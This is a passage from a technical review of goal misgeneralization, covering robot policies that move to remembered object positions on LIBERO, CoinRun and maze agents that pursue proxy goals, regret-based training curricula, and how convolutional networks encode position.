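The drop to 0.58 is good evidence that the cube's colour affected the agent's actions, because an agent that ignored colour would lift the cube equally well after the colours changed sides. The same reasoning applies to the brightness of the sky in the driving task. RSC-SAC breaks up the correlations by replacing one feature of a recorded situation with its value from another situation and using a learned model to predict what would happen next. Its high scores show that the reversed tasks could still be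 done. Training with random noise, a common way to make agents more robust, did not help in the lifting task.

The other four tasks are harder to interpret. In one, the height of a door handle is correlated with the door's distance, and SAC's score falls to 0.08 when Ding and colleagues reverse the correlation. Both features matter for opening the door, so the agent may never have practised the movement that the new combination requires. In another, a nearby driver switches from aggressive to cautious behaviour, which changes the task itself.

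The rewards also don't show whether the agents followed the cue, for example by reaching left for a green cube on the right, or had a capability failure, such as moving erratically. The agents received short lists of numbers, such as positions and colours, rather than camera images. The experiments therefore show that reward-trained control policies can depend on irrelevant features, but not that they infer their task from a camera view as the imitation-trained policies do.

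## Robot policies that repeat motions to remembered positions

Some robot policies score well by moving to where an object stood in the demonstrations. This can work on LIBERO, the simulated benchmark from the camera experiments, because each test repeats a training task with the same instruction, objects and scene. Only the starting positions vary, and only slightly. The benchmark's main tests are four suites of ten tasks each. *ManipScope* (2026) reports that objects start within regions of 5 × 5 cm in LIBERO-Object and mostly 2 × 2 cm in LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Goal.

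In LIBERO-Object, the robot must put a named grocery item in a basket. The requested item is in one of the same two places in all ten tasks, so a policy can link a name such as "salad dressing" to a place and begin the right motion without finding the bottle. The ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share one layout, which allows the same shortcut. The policies learn by imitation, and a path to the usual place matches the demonstrations almost as well as a path to the object.

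*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) showed that a policy needs little to score well on LIBERO. Its small network had 0.09 billion parameters, no pretraining on robot data and no way to read instructions. It received only camera images, the arm's position and a learned code for each task. It succeeded in 99.0, 100, 98.8 and 92.4 per cent of tests in the four suites, and the first three results were within one percentage point of the best published. On RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboCasa, where objects and scenes vary more, the same kind of network was 35 and 60 points behind the best. A policy with a high LIBERO score may therefore have real skill, but the score is not evidence of it.

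The researchers also tested three leading policies on new starting positions drawn from LIBERO's own generator, and the policies' success rates changed by less than one percentage point. So the policies had not memorised the particular test scenes, but the new positions lay within the same few centimetres as the old ones.

### Moving the objects

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changes one aspect of LIBERO at a time. Its main position test swaps two objects and keeps the instruction the same. OpenVLA and π0, two widely used vision-language-action models, scored zero on this test in all four suites on the benchmark's leaderboard. The newer π0.5 scored between 8 and 38 per cent, although it succeeds in about 98 per cent of ordinary LIBERO tests.

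A second test moved the target object by increasing distances. Success fell to zero beyond 0.2 benchmark units for OpenVLA and π0, and beyond about 0.4 for π0.5.

LIBERO-PRO's overall score hides these failures because the average includes tests where the old motion still works, such as those with a reworded instruction or a recoloured object. OpenVLA scores 52 per cent overall but solves none of the position tests. The policy in *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) succeeded in 93 per cent of tests with reworded instructions but only 18 per cent of those with moved objects.

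*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests robot policies under seven kinds of change, two of which concern position. The layout tests add irrelevant objects to the scene or shift and turn the target object. The robot-start tests change the arm's initial joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5, or about 6 to 29 degrees if the unit is radians. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Policy | Original LIBERO | Changed layout | Changed robot start |
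|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 31.6 | 4.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 77.1 | 37.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 70.4 | 6.6 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 70.3 | 24.8 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 34.3 | 50.3 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 39.4 | 30.2 |

The layout scores combine the effects of adding objects and moving the target. When Fei and colleagues separated these effects, extra objects hardly affected π0, π0-fast, UniVLA and WorldVLA, but moving the target substantially lowered their success. Some layout tests leave the target where it was, whereas LIBERO-PRO's swaps always move it and put a wrong object in its place. This difference helps to explain how π0 can score 70 per cent on the layout tests and zero on the swaps.

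### The robot's own coordinates

Many robot policies also receive proprioceptive input, which is the robot's measurement of its own joint angles or gripper position. Suppose the table is 80 cm high in every demonstration, and the gripper closes on a pen when its measured height is 82 cm. A policy could match these demonstrations by lowering the gripper until the camera shows the pen between the fingers, or until the measured height is 82 cm. The second rule needs only one number. On a 72 cm table, the right height is 74 cm, so the second rule closes the gripper 8 cm too high. On a 90 cm table, it drives the gripper towards a point 10 cm too low, inside the table.

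In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0 to make a real robot put a pen in a holder, using demonstrations recorded only at a table height of 80 cm. They then tested the policy 30 times at each of three heights.

| Proprioceptive input | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted to match the new table height | 30 | 30 | 30 |
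| Random noise of up to 5 cm added in training | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| None | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| None, with two wide-angle cameras on the wrist | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The second row is the best evidence of a shortcut. The researchers corrected the height reading by the change in table height, so in the example above it would again read 82 cm when the gripper reached the pen. This correction alone restored full success, which shows that the policy could see and grasp the pen at the new heights and that the uncorrected reading had caused the failures.

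The result was similar when Zhao and colleagues moved the holder 5 and 10 cm across the table from the one place it had stood in all the demonstrations. Success was zero with proprioceptive input and 58 per cent without it, using the wide-angle cameras. Averaged over their real-robot tasks, removing the input raised success from 0 to 85 per cent at new heights and from 6 to 64 per cent at new horizontal positions. The horizontal average includes a shirt-folding task in which they moved the robot's arms by 15 cm instead of moving the shirt. Removing the input hardly changed success in the original positions.

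Removing the input worked only when the policy's actions were relative movements of the gripper, such as "3 cm down", which are the same at any table height. Policies that output absolute coordinates scored zero in the new positions because they had never produced the coordinates needed there. Policies that output relative changes in joint angle also failed, because the same change moves the gripper differently depending on the arm's pose.

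The overhead camera caused a similar problem. When the holder was 20 cm from its usual place, the policy without proprioceptive input failed every attempt with the overhead camera and succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts without it. Moving the holder changes its position in the overhead image, but a wrist camera's view stays much the same once the gripper is close. It isn't clear whether the policy used the overhead image as a position cue or failed simply because the image was unfamiliar.

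More varied demonstrations helped surprisingly little. Zhao and colleagues recorded 30 at each centimetre from 75 to 84 cm, but a policy with proprioceptive input trained on these succeeded in only 12 per cent of tests at 72 and 90 cm. Removing proprioception has drawbacks, however. Gerigk and colleagues point out that other tasks may need it, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a policy relying on vision alone may need more fine-tuning when the background changes. Proprioception also cannot be the only source of the shortcut, because OpenVLA takes only images and words as input and still fails LIBERO-PRO's position tests.

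### Remembered place or missing skill

A policy that misses a moved object might be heading for a remembered position, or it might be unable to see or reach the object in its new position. Success rates can't distinguish these cases, so researchers also look at what the arm does when it misses.

When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing from the scene, the robot arm still went to the bottle's usual position and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. Poor perception or imprecise control would not send the arm so precisely to the old position. These are individual examples, and the researchers don't report how often they occurred.

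When Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters, the arm moved almost exactly as before. Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as usual in LIBERO-Object. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell nearly to zero, and the arm usually fetched the original target. In one case it picked up the alphabet soup when the instruction asked for butter. The arm grasped the wrong object competently, so a general lack of motor skill can't explain the failures. But nothing had moved in these scenes, so the policy might have recognised the usual object by sight rather than by its position.

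The policies use the camera images rather than replaying movements blindly. When Fei and colleagues replaced all the images with black frames, the success rate fell to almost zero.

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison of a robot's motions with the demonstrated ones, changing the instruction or the objects' positions in 381 tests of π0.5. In 69 per cent of tests, the arm followed the original task's motion, another demonstrated task's motion, or a mixture. It did at least approximately what the changed task required in 27 per cent, and moved without any coherent aim in only 4 per cent. A second person labelled 117 of the tests and largely agreed about which motions were familiar. GR00T-N1.7, a VLA with a different design, followed familiar motions in 73 per cent of the same tests.

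Their tests in LIBERO-Object distinguish how π0.5 chooses a target from how it reaches one. When the researchers moved the target by 10 cm, π0.5 followed it by sight. When they swapped two objects, it often went to the target's old position and took the wrong object. They then swapped the objects and also shifted the one now in the target's old position. In all nine of these tests, the arm followed the wrong object to its shifted position. The policy had evidently learned roughly where to go and used vision to find whatever object was there.

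This account fits π0.5 better than a fixed path to fixed coordinates does. It also explains why instructions seem irrelevant in some tests and not in others. In LIBERO-Object, the scene alone usually identifies the task. In LIBERO-Goal, where all tasks share a scene, changing the instruction often made π0.5 perform a different demonstrated task, though not the requested one. Older policies may be closer to fixed replay, since Zhou and colleagues report that the arm moved towards an object's original location even when the object had been displaced only slightly.

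The evidence is less clear for larger displacements and for changes to the robot's starting pose. A changed starting pose alters both the images and the joint readings, and it requires movements that the demonstrations may not contain. Jiang and colleagues object more generally that LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus both test conditions outside the training range, so a low score might only mean that a policy generalises poorly.

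Jiang and colleagues also tested policies on CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, in which a policy has to complete chains of five tasks. The blocks on the table start anywhere within a certain range during training, but the official test always uses the same positions and orientations. When Jiang and colleagues drew new positions and orientations from the training range, the average number of completed tasks fell from 4.17 to 3.14 for X-VLA, from 3.24 to 2.50 for GR-1 and from 2.37 to 1.87 for RoboFlamingo. These drops can't be explained by positions outside the training range, or by policies memorising the blocks' usual place in the demonstrations, since the blocks had no usual place. Developers may have favoured models that happened to do well in the official test, or its block positions may be easier than average.

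Retraining shows whether a type of network can learn the missing behaviour. Chen and colleagues generated mirrored and shifted versions of LIBERO scenes, in which the same instruction required a different motion, and trained π0.5 on each original demonstration together with its altered version. Success after position swaps rose from 36 to 59 per cent. On a real arm, success at unseen positions rose from 3 to 35 out of 40. Each policy used 400 demonstrations, so the difference came from the variety of the demonstrations and the way the policy trained on them.

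The altered scenes also had to look different from the originals. In an early version, Chen and colleagues mirrored LIBERO-Object scenes from front to back, which left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success in the ordinary tests fell from 94 to 24 per cent, apparently because the policy could no longer distinguish scenes that required one motion from scenes that required the other.

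### Current results

By late 2026, several systems did much better than π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO's position swaps, but none of the VLAs came close to its ordinary LIBERO score in all four suites. The table gives success rates in per cent. The first three rows come from *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026), and the last from *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026).

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
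|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 20 | 17 | 38 | 8 |
| X-VLA | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Video Prediction Policy 2 | 54 | 58 | 37 | 20 |
| RageVLA | 53 | 94 | no better than π0.5 | 51 |

RageVLA, published in November 2026, has the highest overall LIBERO-PRO score among VLAs, at 72 per cent, or 73 for a larger version. One part of its network finds the objects and passes their coordinates to another part, which chooses actions. Singh and Kanjilal trained it on about 130,000 simulated demonstrations, nearly all with objects in new places. When they shuffled the object coordinates given to the policy but left the camera images unchanged, success in LIBERO-Object fell from 96.5 to 21.5 per cent. Shuffling the coordinates would not have affected a policy that replayed memorised paths. RageVLA also succeeded in 86.5 per cent of tests after they moved the target by 28 cm.

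Systems that plan with a language model depend less on the demonstrated positions. The model in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) succeeded in 57.5 per cent of position swaps. It performs worse than π0.5 on ordinary LIBERO tasks, but its score fell by only 7 to 15 points per suite under the benchmark's changes. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) lists a higher score, 82.4 per cent across position swaps and changed tasks, for Harness VLA, which uses the language model Claude Opus 4.7.

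Scores on LIBERO-Plus are higher. The policy in *REKI* (2026) scored 90.4 per cent overall after fine-tuning on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. *One View, One Action* (2026) lists 85.1 per cent on changed layouts for a policy called VLA-JEPA. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2 per cent on changed robot starting positions, where π0 had scored 6.6 per cent.

A policy can score well on LIBERO-Plus and still cope poorly with swapped objects. ΔWAM reports that π0.5 scores about 86 per cent on LIBERO-Plus overall but averages about 21 per cent on LIBERO-PRO's swaps. ΔWAM also states that its own method does not by itself solve large rearrangements of objects.

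## How often the shortcut must fail during training

Demonstrations with objects in new places made several robot policies less dependent on remembered positions. In games, a program can generate any mixture of levels, so researchers can measure how often a shortcut must fail before an agent stops relying on it. With ordinary training, that figure has ranged from about 1 to 10 per cent of levels. Methods that search for levels where the agent does badly can work when the shortcut fails in far fewer levels.

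### Moving the coin or the cheese during training

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents on mixtures of levels, some with the coin at the right end as usual and others with it at a random spot. With random coins in just 2 per cent of the levels, or about 2,000 of 100,000, the agents were already much better at going for the coin in the test, and larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues' agent had not learned to go for the coin even after almost 100 million levels with the coin at the end.

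Shah and colleagues also varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. When they spread coins evenly over the rightmost 20 per cent, the agent learned to go for coins anywhere, including positions much further left than any in training. At least two thirds of these training levels must have had the coin short of the end, so running to the end often failed, though the coin was never far away. Langosco and colleagues' 2 per cent mixture also worked. Running to the end rarely failed in that mixture, but when it did, the coin was sometimes most of the level's length away.

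The shortcut was harder to remove in the maze. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region at the top right, and trained agents with regions of size 1 to 16. Performance in fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. Even a two-by-two region would put the cheese outside the corner cell in three quarters of the levels, so the rule of going to the corner must have failed often during training.

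A likely reason is that widening the region replaces one positional shortcut with another. While the region is small, an agent that goes to the top right and then looks for the cheese earns nearly full reward, and fails only when the cheese is somewhere else. The same kind of rule would have worked in Shah and colleagues' CoinRun levels, yet their agent didn't learn it. This may be because the CoinRun picture scrolls with the character, so a coin near the end of the level looks much like a coin near the start. The maze agent sees the whole maze at once, so cheese at the bottom left appears in a part of the image where it never appeared in training. No experiment has tested this explanation.

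### What a rare failure costs

Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated how little an agent can lose by following a shortcut that rarely fails. Let V(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ under the true goal, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The policy's regret is its shortfall from the best possible return in that level:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. In their maze game, Cheese in the Corner, reaching the cheese in d steps is worth γ^(d−1), with γ = 0.999. If the cheese is ten steps away, the best return is 0.991. A mouse that goes to the empty corner and stays there earns nothing, so its regret is also 0.991. If walls cut the cheese off completely, every policy earns nothing and has no regret.

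A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly falls more than C short of the best true return. Only one such policy has to fall short, because another might pass over the cheese on its way to the corner. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β, which is larger, when the agent is in use after training. On all other levels, called non-distinguishing, pursuing the proxy loses no true return.

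Real training doesn't find a perfect policy, so suppose it can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy perfectly and, once in use, falls more than βC short of the best return. The proof relies on a short sum. The policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in distinguishing ones, so

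average loss in training ≤ (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α.

With α = 1 per cent, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in training. If β = 95 per cent of later levels are distinguishing and C is 0.9, it loses more than 0.855 on those later levels overall. As β and C approach 1, its loss also approaches 1.

In CoinRun, an agent that ignores the coin loses even less reward during training, because it often hits a moved coin anyway. Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent missed about 41 per cent of moved coins. At that rate, an agent that ignores the coin would lose about 0.8 per cent of the reward when 2 per cent of levels have randomly placed coins. The theorem does not explain why Langosco and colleagues' agents changed so much for so little reward. It establishes only that training may produce the wrong goal when α is small, and by design it leaves out the inductive biases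 that determine whether it does.

### Measured thresholds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games on a 13-by-13 grid and trained agents on them. They used domain randomization, the standard method, which draws every batch of training levels from the same fixed mixture. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent, and included 0 and 100 per cent for comparison. The last column of the table gives the approximate share at which agents stopped pursuing the wrong goal.

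| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same cell | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

In Cheese on a Dish, only the cheese earns a reward, but touching either object ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish gets nothing. Keys and Chests is based on the game in which Langosco and colleagues saw an agent try to collect the keys in its inventory display. That agent was trained with twice as many chests as keys and tested with twice as many keys as chests. In testing, it also routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

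Below the thresholds, the agents still did well in ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they competently reached the corner or the dish. In Keys and Chests, training only on distinguishing levels caused a different problem. Those agents had never seen a shortage of keys, and they did worse when keys were scarce.

The thresholds also depend on how prominent the cue is. The agents received a stack of grids, each marking the positions of one kind of object, and the researchers repeated the dish's grid six times. When they included it only once, like the cheese's, agents were fairly robust even if the shortcut failed in only a small share of training levels. The extra copies made domain randomization much more likely to produce dish-seeking agents, although the levels and rewards were the same.

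Longer training helped a little. When 0.1 per cent of the levels in Cheese on a Dish were distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped going to the dish as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, because more training should bring the policy closer to the best return and so reduce ε. At lower shares, even 1,500 million steps were not enough.

### Why 2 per cent was enough in CoinRun

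The CoinRun result isn't directly comparable with the 10 per cent thresholds, though they seem to conflict. Langosco and colleagues tried no share between zero and 2 per cent, so a smaller one might also have worked. They also report a large improvement at 2 per cent rather than a complete fix, so a stricter standard could give a higher threshold.

CoinRun may also make the correct goal easier to discover than the maze does. When the agent accidentally hits a moved coin, it gets a reward in the middle of a level, where the critic predicts little reward, so training strongly reinforces whatever the agent did just before. A mouse heading for the corner of a maze is less likely to find cheese in a side passage by accident, and if it misses the cheese, it gets no reward that would teach it to seek cheese.

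The training settings also differed. Langosco and colleagues used a learning rate ten times that of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. They also gave ten times as much weight to keeping the agent's actions varied as the later study did in its two cheese games. Varied actions help an agent find unexpected rewards, but Keys and Chests used the same weight as CoinRun and still needed about 10 per cent, so the difference in weight can't be the whole explanation.

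When distinguishing levels appear in training could matter as well as how often. In all these experiments, the mixture of levels stayed the same throughout training. Brown and Young found that maze agents kept their preferences for the colour and shape of an early goal after later training on a different one. If positional habits persist in the same way, distinguishing levels introduced late in training may have to be more common, though nobody has tested this with moved coins or cheese.

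### Episodes that end too soon

A training episode can also end before the agent reaches the situation that would correct it. Shah and colleagues show this in Monster Gridworld, where an agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but each one destroys a monster on contact. Once the monsters are gone, shields are useless and the agent should collect only apples.

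One group of agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, these agents destroyed most of the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. The longer episodes used the same kind of starting grid and the same rewards, but they included periods without monsters. Even in the short episodes, apples always gave a reward and shields never did, but this evidence against the wrong goal was too weak to matter because an agent that always preferred shields lost little reward in 25 steps.

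### Training against the worst levels

Instead of relying on a fixed share of distinguishing levels, training can look for levels in which the agent has high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse this as a game between the agent and an adversary. The adversary picks the mixture of levels Λ with the highest average regret G(π; Λ), and the agent picks the policy that makes this worst case as small as possible:

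minimise over π: max over Λ of G(π; Λ).

This is the minimax expected regret objective. By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of the best solution also comes within ε of the best possible return on any later mixture of levels, whatever the values of α and β. The theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole level, so a single policy can act optimally in every level and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mixture. A mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0.991 in the ten-step level described earlier, which rules out that policy even if the ordinary generator would produce the level only once in a million times.

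Conversely, a policy that comes within ε of the best return on every possible mixture must satisfy the minimax criterion. If the adversary finds the worst mixture only approximately, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the adversary's error.

The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see everything. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two closed doors and the mouse can open only one. The best it can do against the adversary is guess, which gives a regret of about 0.5. The criterion then gives the agent no reason to reduce its regret below 0.5 in any other level, including levels where the cheese is visible and away from the corner. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how learning can stagnate once the agent reaches this bound everywhere, because the adversary then offers only levels where the agent can't improve.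 The paper proposes a refined objective to avoid this.

Training on the levels where the agent earns the least leads the adversary to choose impossible levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Cheese in the Corner, mazes with unreachable cheese made up around 80 per cent of the adversary's collection for most training mixtures, compared with about 18 per cent of the ordinary generator's output. The resulting agents did badly even in normal levels. Using regret instead avoids this problem because an impossible level has a regret of zero.

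### How rare levels fill the buffer

Prioritized level replay, or PLR, approximates the adversary with a buffer of levels. The version in these experiments holds 4,096 levels and alternates between search rounds and training rounds. In a search round, PLR generates new levels from the ordinary mixture and has the agent play them without learning. It then estimates the agent's regret in each level and stores the levels with the highest estimates. In a training round, it draws levels from the buffer, trains the agent on them with PPO and updates their regret estimates.

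Suppose 1 per cent of generated levels are distinguishing, meaning that the cheese is away from the corner, and a search round tries 256 levels, one for each copy of the game running in parallel. Two or three of them will be distinguishing. A competent corner-seeking agent has high regret in these levels and almost none in the others, so PLR stores the distinguishing levels and trains the agent on them repeatedly. As the agent learns to find the cheese, its regret in those levels falls and other levels replace them.

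PLR runs about two search rounds for every training round, or about 12,000 search rounds in a full training run with the study's settings. If 1 per cent of generated levels are distinguishing, this search finds about 31,000 of them, far more than the buffer can hold. If only 0.001 per cent are distinguishing, it finds about 31, and PLR can only repeat the levels it finds.

A related method, ACCEL (adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels), can turn one distinguishing level into many. After each training round, it makes a series of small random changes to the levels it has just used, estimates the agent's regret in the altered versions and stores the best candidates. In the main experiments, the edits to a cheese level could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting point, but they never moved the cheese, so they couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

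In all three games, regret-based training produced agents with the right goal at shares where domain randomization did not. In Cheese in the Corner, domain randomization needed a share of 10 per cent, while every regret-based method worked at 1 per cent and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact knowledge of the regret performed best and was robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to 0.001 per cent. PLR with estimated regret was the least robust overall.

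ACCEL's robustness depends on what its edits can change. In another version of ACCEL, the last edit put the cheese at a random spot, and agents learned to find the cheese even when the ordinary generator never moved it. In a third version, the last edit put the cheese back in the corner in all but a fraction α of cases. This version was less robust than the standard one because most edited copies of a useful level were no longer useful.

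The methods also selected distinguishing levels disproportionately often when those levels kept the cheese near the corner, and in some cases the agents went on to find cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization did badly in the same test, however large the region around the corner was.

A training run in the cheese games took about 80 minutes with regret-based selection and 40 without, because the agent also has to play levels it doesn't learn from. The extra time can't account for the whole benefit of regret-based selection, however. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization with 1,500 million steps and very few distinguishing levels still did worse than most regret-based methods with 200 million steps.

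Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one agent from each training configuration and tested it on 122 cheese positions in a single maze. Agents trained with better methods or larger shares found the cheese in more places, but some still failed at certain positions, which an average score can conceal.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

Regret depends on the best possible return, which is usually unknown. In their small mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues could calculate it from the shortest path to the cheese. For Keys and Chests, they had a program compare 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests. Elsewhere, a practical estimate is

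estimated regret = best return ever achieved in the level − current average return.

The estimated regret is too low if the agent has never done well in the level. In Keys and Chests, an agent can open at most three chests in either kind of level. When there are ten chests, it easily comes across some while carrying a key, so its best score soon approaches the maximum. When there are only three, an agent that mostly collects keys might never have opened more than one. Its best and average scores would both be about 1, so its estimated regret would be zero, although it could have earned about 2 more.

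With this estimate, ACCEL did worse in Keys and Chests than domain randomization. The estimate's errors affected ACCEL even more than PLR, apparently because editing produces more of the levels that the estimate scores highly. ACCEL succeeded with exact regret, so the failure came from the estimate, not the minimax objective.

The problem extends beyond this game. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues found that commonly used approximations of regret do not correlate with true regret. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 paper on level selection for driving scenarios, reports a related concern that regret-based scores become noisy when rewards are rare, as in the cheese games, which have exactly one reward per level.

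An alternative is to select levels by learnability, which *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes as favouring levels that the agent sometimes solves but hasn't mastered. Learnability is easier to measure than regret, but it may not help correct a wrong goal. An agent that always goes to the corner never solves levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so this rule would skip the levels the agent most needs. Occasional accidental successes might be enough for the rule to select them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied how the method affects goal misgeneralization.

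Better regret estimates are the more direct solution. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called Maximised Negative Advantage, which identifies challenging levels better than earlier estimates. Combined with a level generator that receives more frequent feedback, it consistently outperforms existing methods, especially in larger environments. The method is meant to improve performance in new levels generally, and it is not yet known whether the estimate would also identify the levels that correct an agent's goal, which the standard estimate failed to do in Keys and Chests.

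### When no training level can correct the agent

Regret-based selection can work without the designer knowing the proxy goal in advance, but it requires access to some levels where the proxy fails and the reward is correct. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) covers the case where no such levels are available, as when CoinRun's coin is always in the same place. If training may produce any capable agent that is optimal in the training situations, it may produce one that pursues the proxy competently everywhere, so the designer needs some other source of information.

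Researchers can look for a shortcut by reading the policy itself. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains agents whose policy is a decision tree, a readable series of if-then tests. In its example, the goal is always in the top-right corner and a patch of lava never moves. The tree shows that the agent has learned a rule for this one layout and not the general goal. Reading the tree reveals this problem before anyone moves the goal, but doesn't correct it. A tree that worked directly from the pixels of a game like CoinRun would also be much harder to read.

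The agent could also ask an expert for help. In Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, the agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had already passed the coin. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping many different policies that all fit the training data and deferring to a person when they disagree. In the maze, a corner-seeking policy and a cheese-seeking policy would disagree as soon as their routes diverged, before the agent had gone far in the wrong direction. But this works only if training produces both policies, and ten networks trained in the same way might all go to the corner. An agent that acts only when every policy agrees may also ask for help too often, while one that takes a weighted average depends heavily on the weights.

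The designer can also describe the goal in words. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a 2023 master's thesis by Giulio Starace that investigates whether natural-language task descriptions can bias an agent towards the intended goal. A description can help only if the agent has learned the meaning of the words from other tasks or pretraining. If every training episode comes with the sentence "get the cheese" and the cheese is always in the corner, the sentence could just as well mean "go to the corner". Even pretrained models may not use the words when the scene already identifies the task, as shown by the robot policies that ignored their instructions.

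Language models that act as agents understand such descriptions much better, but they also have associations of their own. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed one in grid worlds and stated the goal in its prompt. The agent always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, but it also picked up the key in 17 per cent of episodes in which the key had no use. Given two paths to the goal, one of them with a useless key on it, it collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time. The study suggests that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt did not always override this association.

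## Why networks learn position and colour easily

When two cues predict the reward equally well, the network and the training algorithm determine which one the agent follows, because both make some cues easier to learn than others. Much of the evidence for this comes from image classifiers rather than agents.

### Position from the edges of the image

A convolutional filter has the same weights everywhere in the image, so a cheese detector responds as strongly to cheese at the top right as at the bottom left, except near the edges. A 3 × 3 filter centred on an edge pixel extends beyond the image, and most networks fill the missing places with zeros (zero padding). For example, if a filter's nine weights are all 1 and every pixel in the image has the value 1, the filter's output is 9 in the interior, 6 along an edge and 4 in a corner. The next layer can detect this difference, and each further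 layer carries the information about position deeper into the image.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, measured the effect in networks trained to classify photographs. They froze the networks' weights and trained one small extra layer on the networks' channels to produce a picture that gets steadily brighter from left to right, whatever the photograph shows. The rank correlation with the correct picture was 0.742 for VGG16 and 0.933 for the deeper ResNet-152, compared with 0.012 when the same extra layer worked directly on the photographs. With blank white images, which contain no objects that could indicate position, the correlations were 0.873 for VGG16 and 0.994 for ResNet-152.

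Without zero padding, VGG16's correlation fell to 0.381. Part of this drop may have occurred because the researchers kept weights that the network had learned with padding. But adding padding to the extra layer alone raised its score from 0.012 to 0.274 with one ring of zeros and 0.397 with two, so padding does provide information about position. Even a very small network can use this information. In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020), a network that took each channel's maximum after a single convolutional layer learned to report a patch's location perfectly.

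### A separate weight for every place

Many game-playing agents also have a more direct source of position. After the last convolutional layer, the network flattens its channels, listing all their values in one long row for the dense layer. Impala-CNN, a 15-layer network common in Procgen research, does this. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) compared it with a version that uses global average pooling, which replaces each channel with its average. In the double-width networks, the last convolutional layer produces 64 channels of 8 × 8 values, and the dense layer has 256 units, each with one weight per input and one added constant.

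| | Flattening | Global average pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the dense layer | 8 × 8 × 64 = 4,096 | 64 |
| Weights | 4,096 × 256 = 1,048,576 | 64 × 256 = 16,384 |
| Weights and constants | 1,048,832 | 16,640 |
| Share of the whole network's parameters | 73% | 4% |

Flattening gives each of the 64 places its own 16,384 weights. Suppose one channel detects cheese and is zero wherever there is none. Training changes a weight in proportion to the value it multiplies. If the cheese is always at the top right, the weights for the channel's other 63 places multiply zero and receive no correction, so the dense layer learns nothing about cheese in those places. With pooling, the channel's average is the same wherever the cheese is, apart from edge effects.

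In *An Intriguing Failing of Convolutional Neural Networks and the CoordConv Solution*, Liu, Lehman and colleagues (2018) used supervised learning to train networks to report the coordinates of a single white pixel in a 64 × 64 image. A network with dense layers was off by less than half a pixel on average when its training pixels came from all over the image, but the same design failed completely in a quadrant left out of training. A smaller network with global pooling was off by about five pixels in the missing quadrant, although it did poorly when the training pixels came from the whole image.

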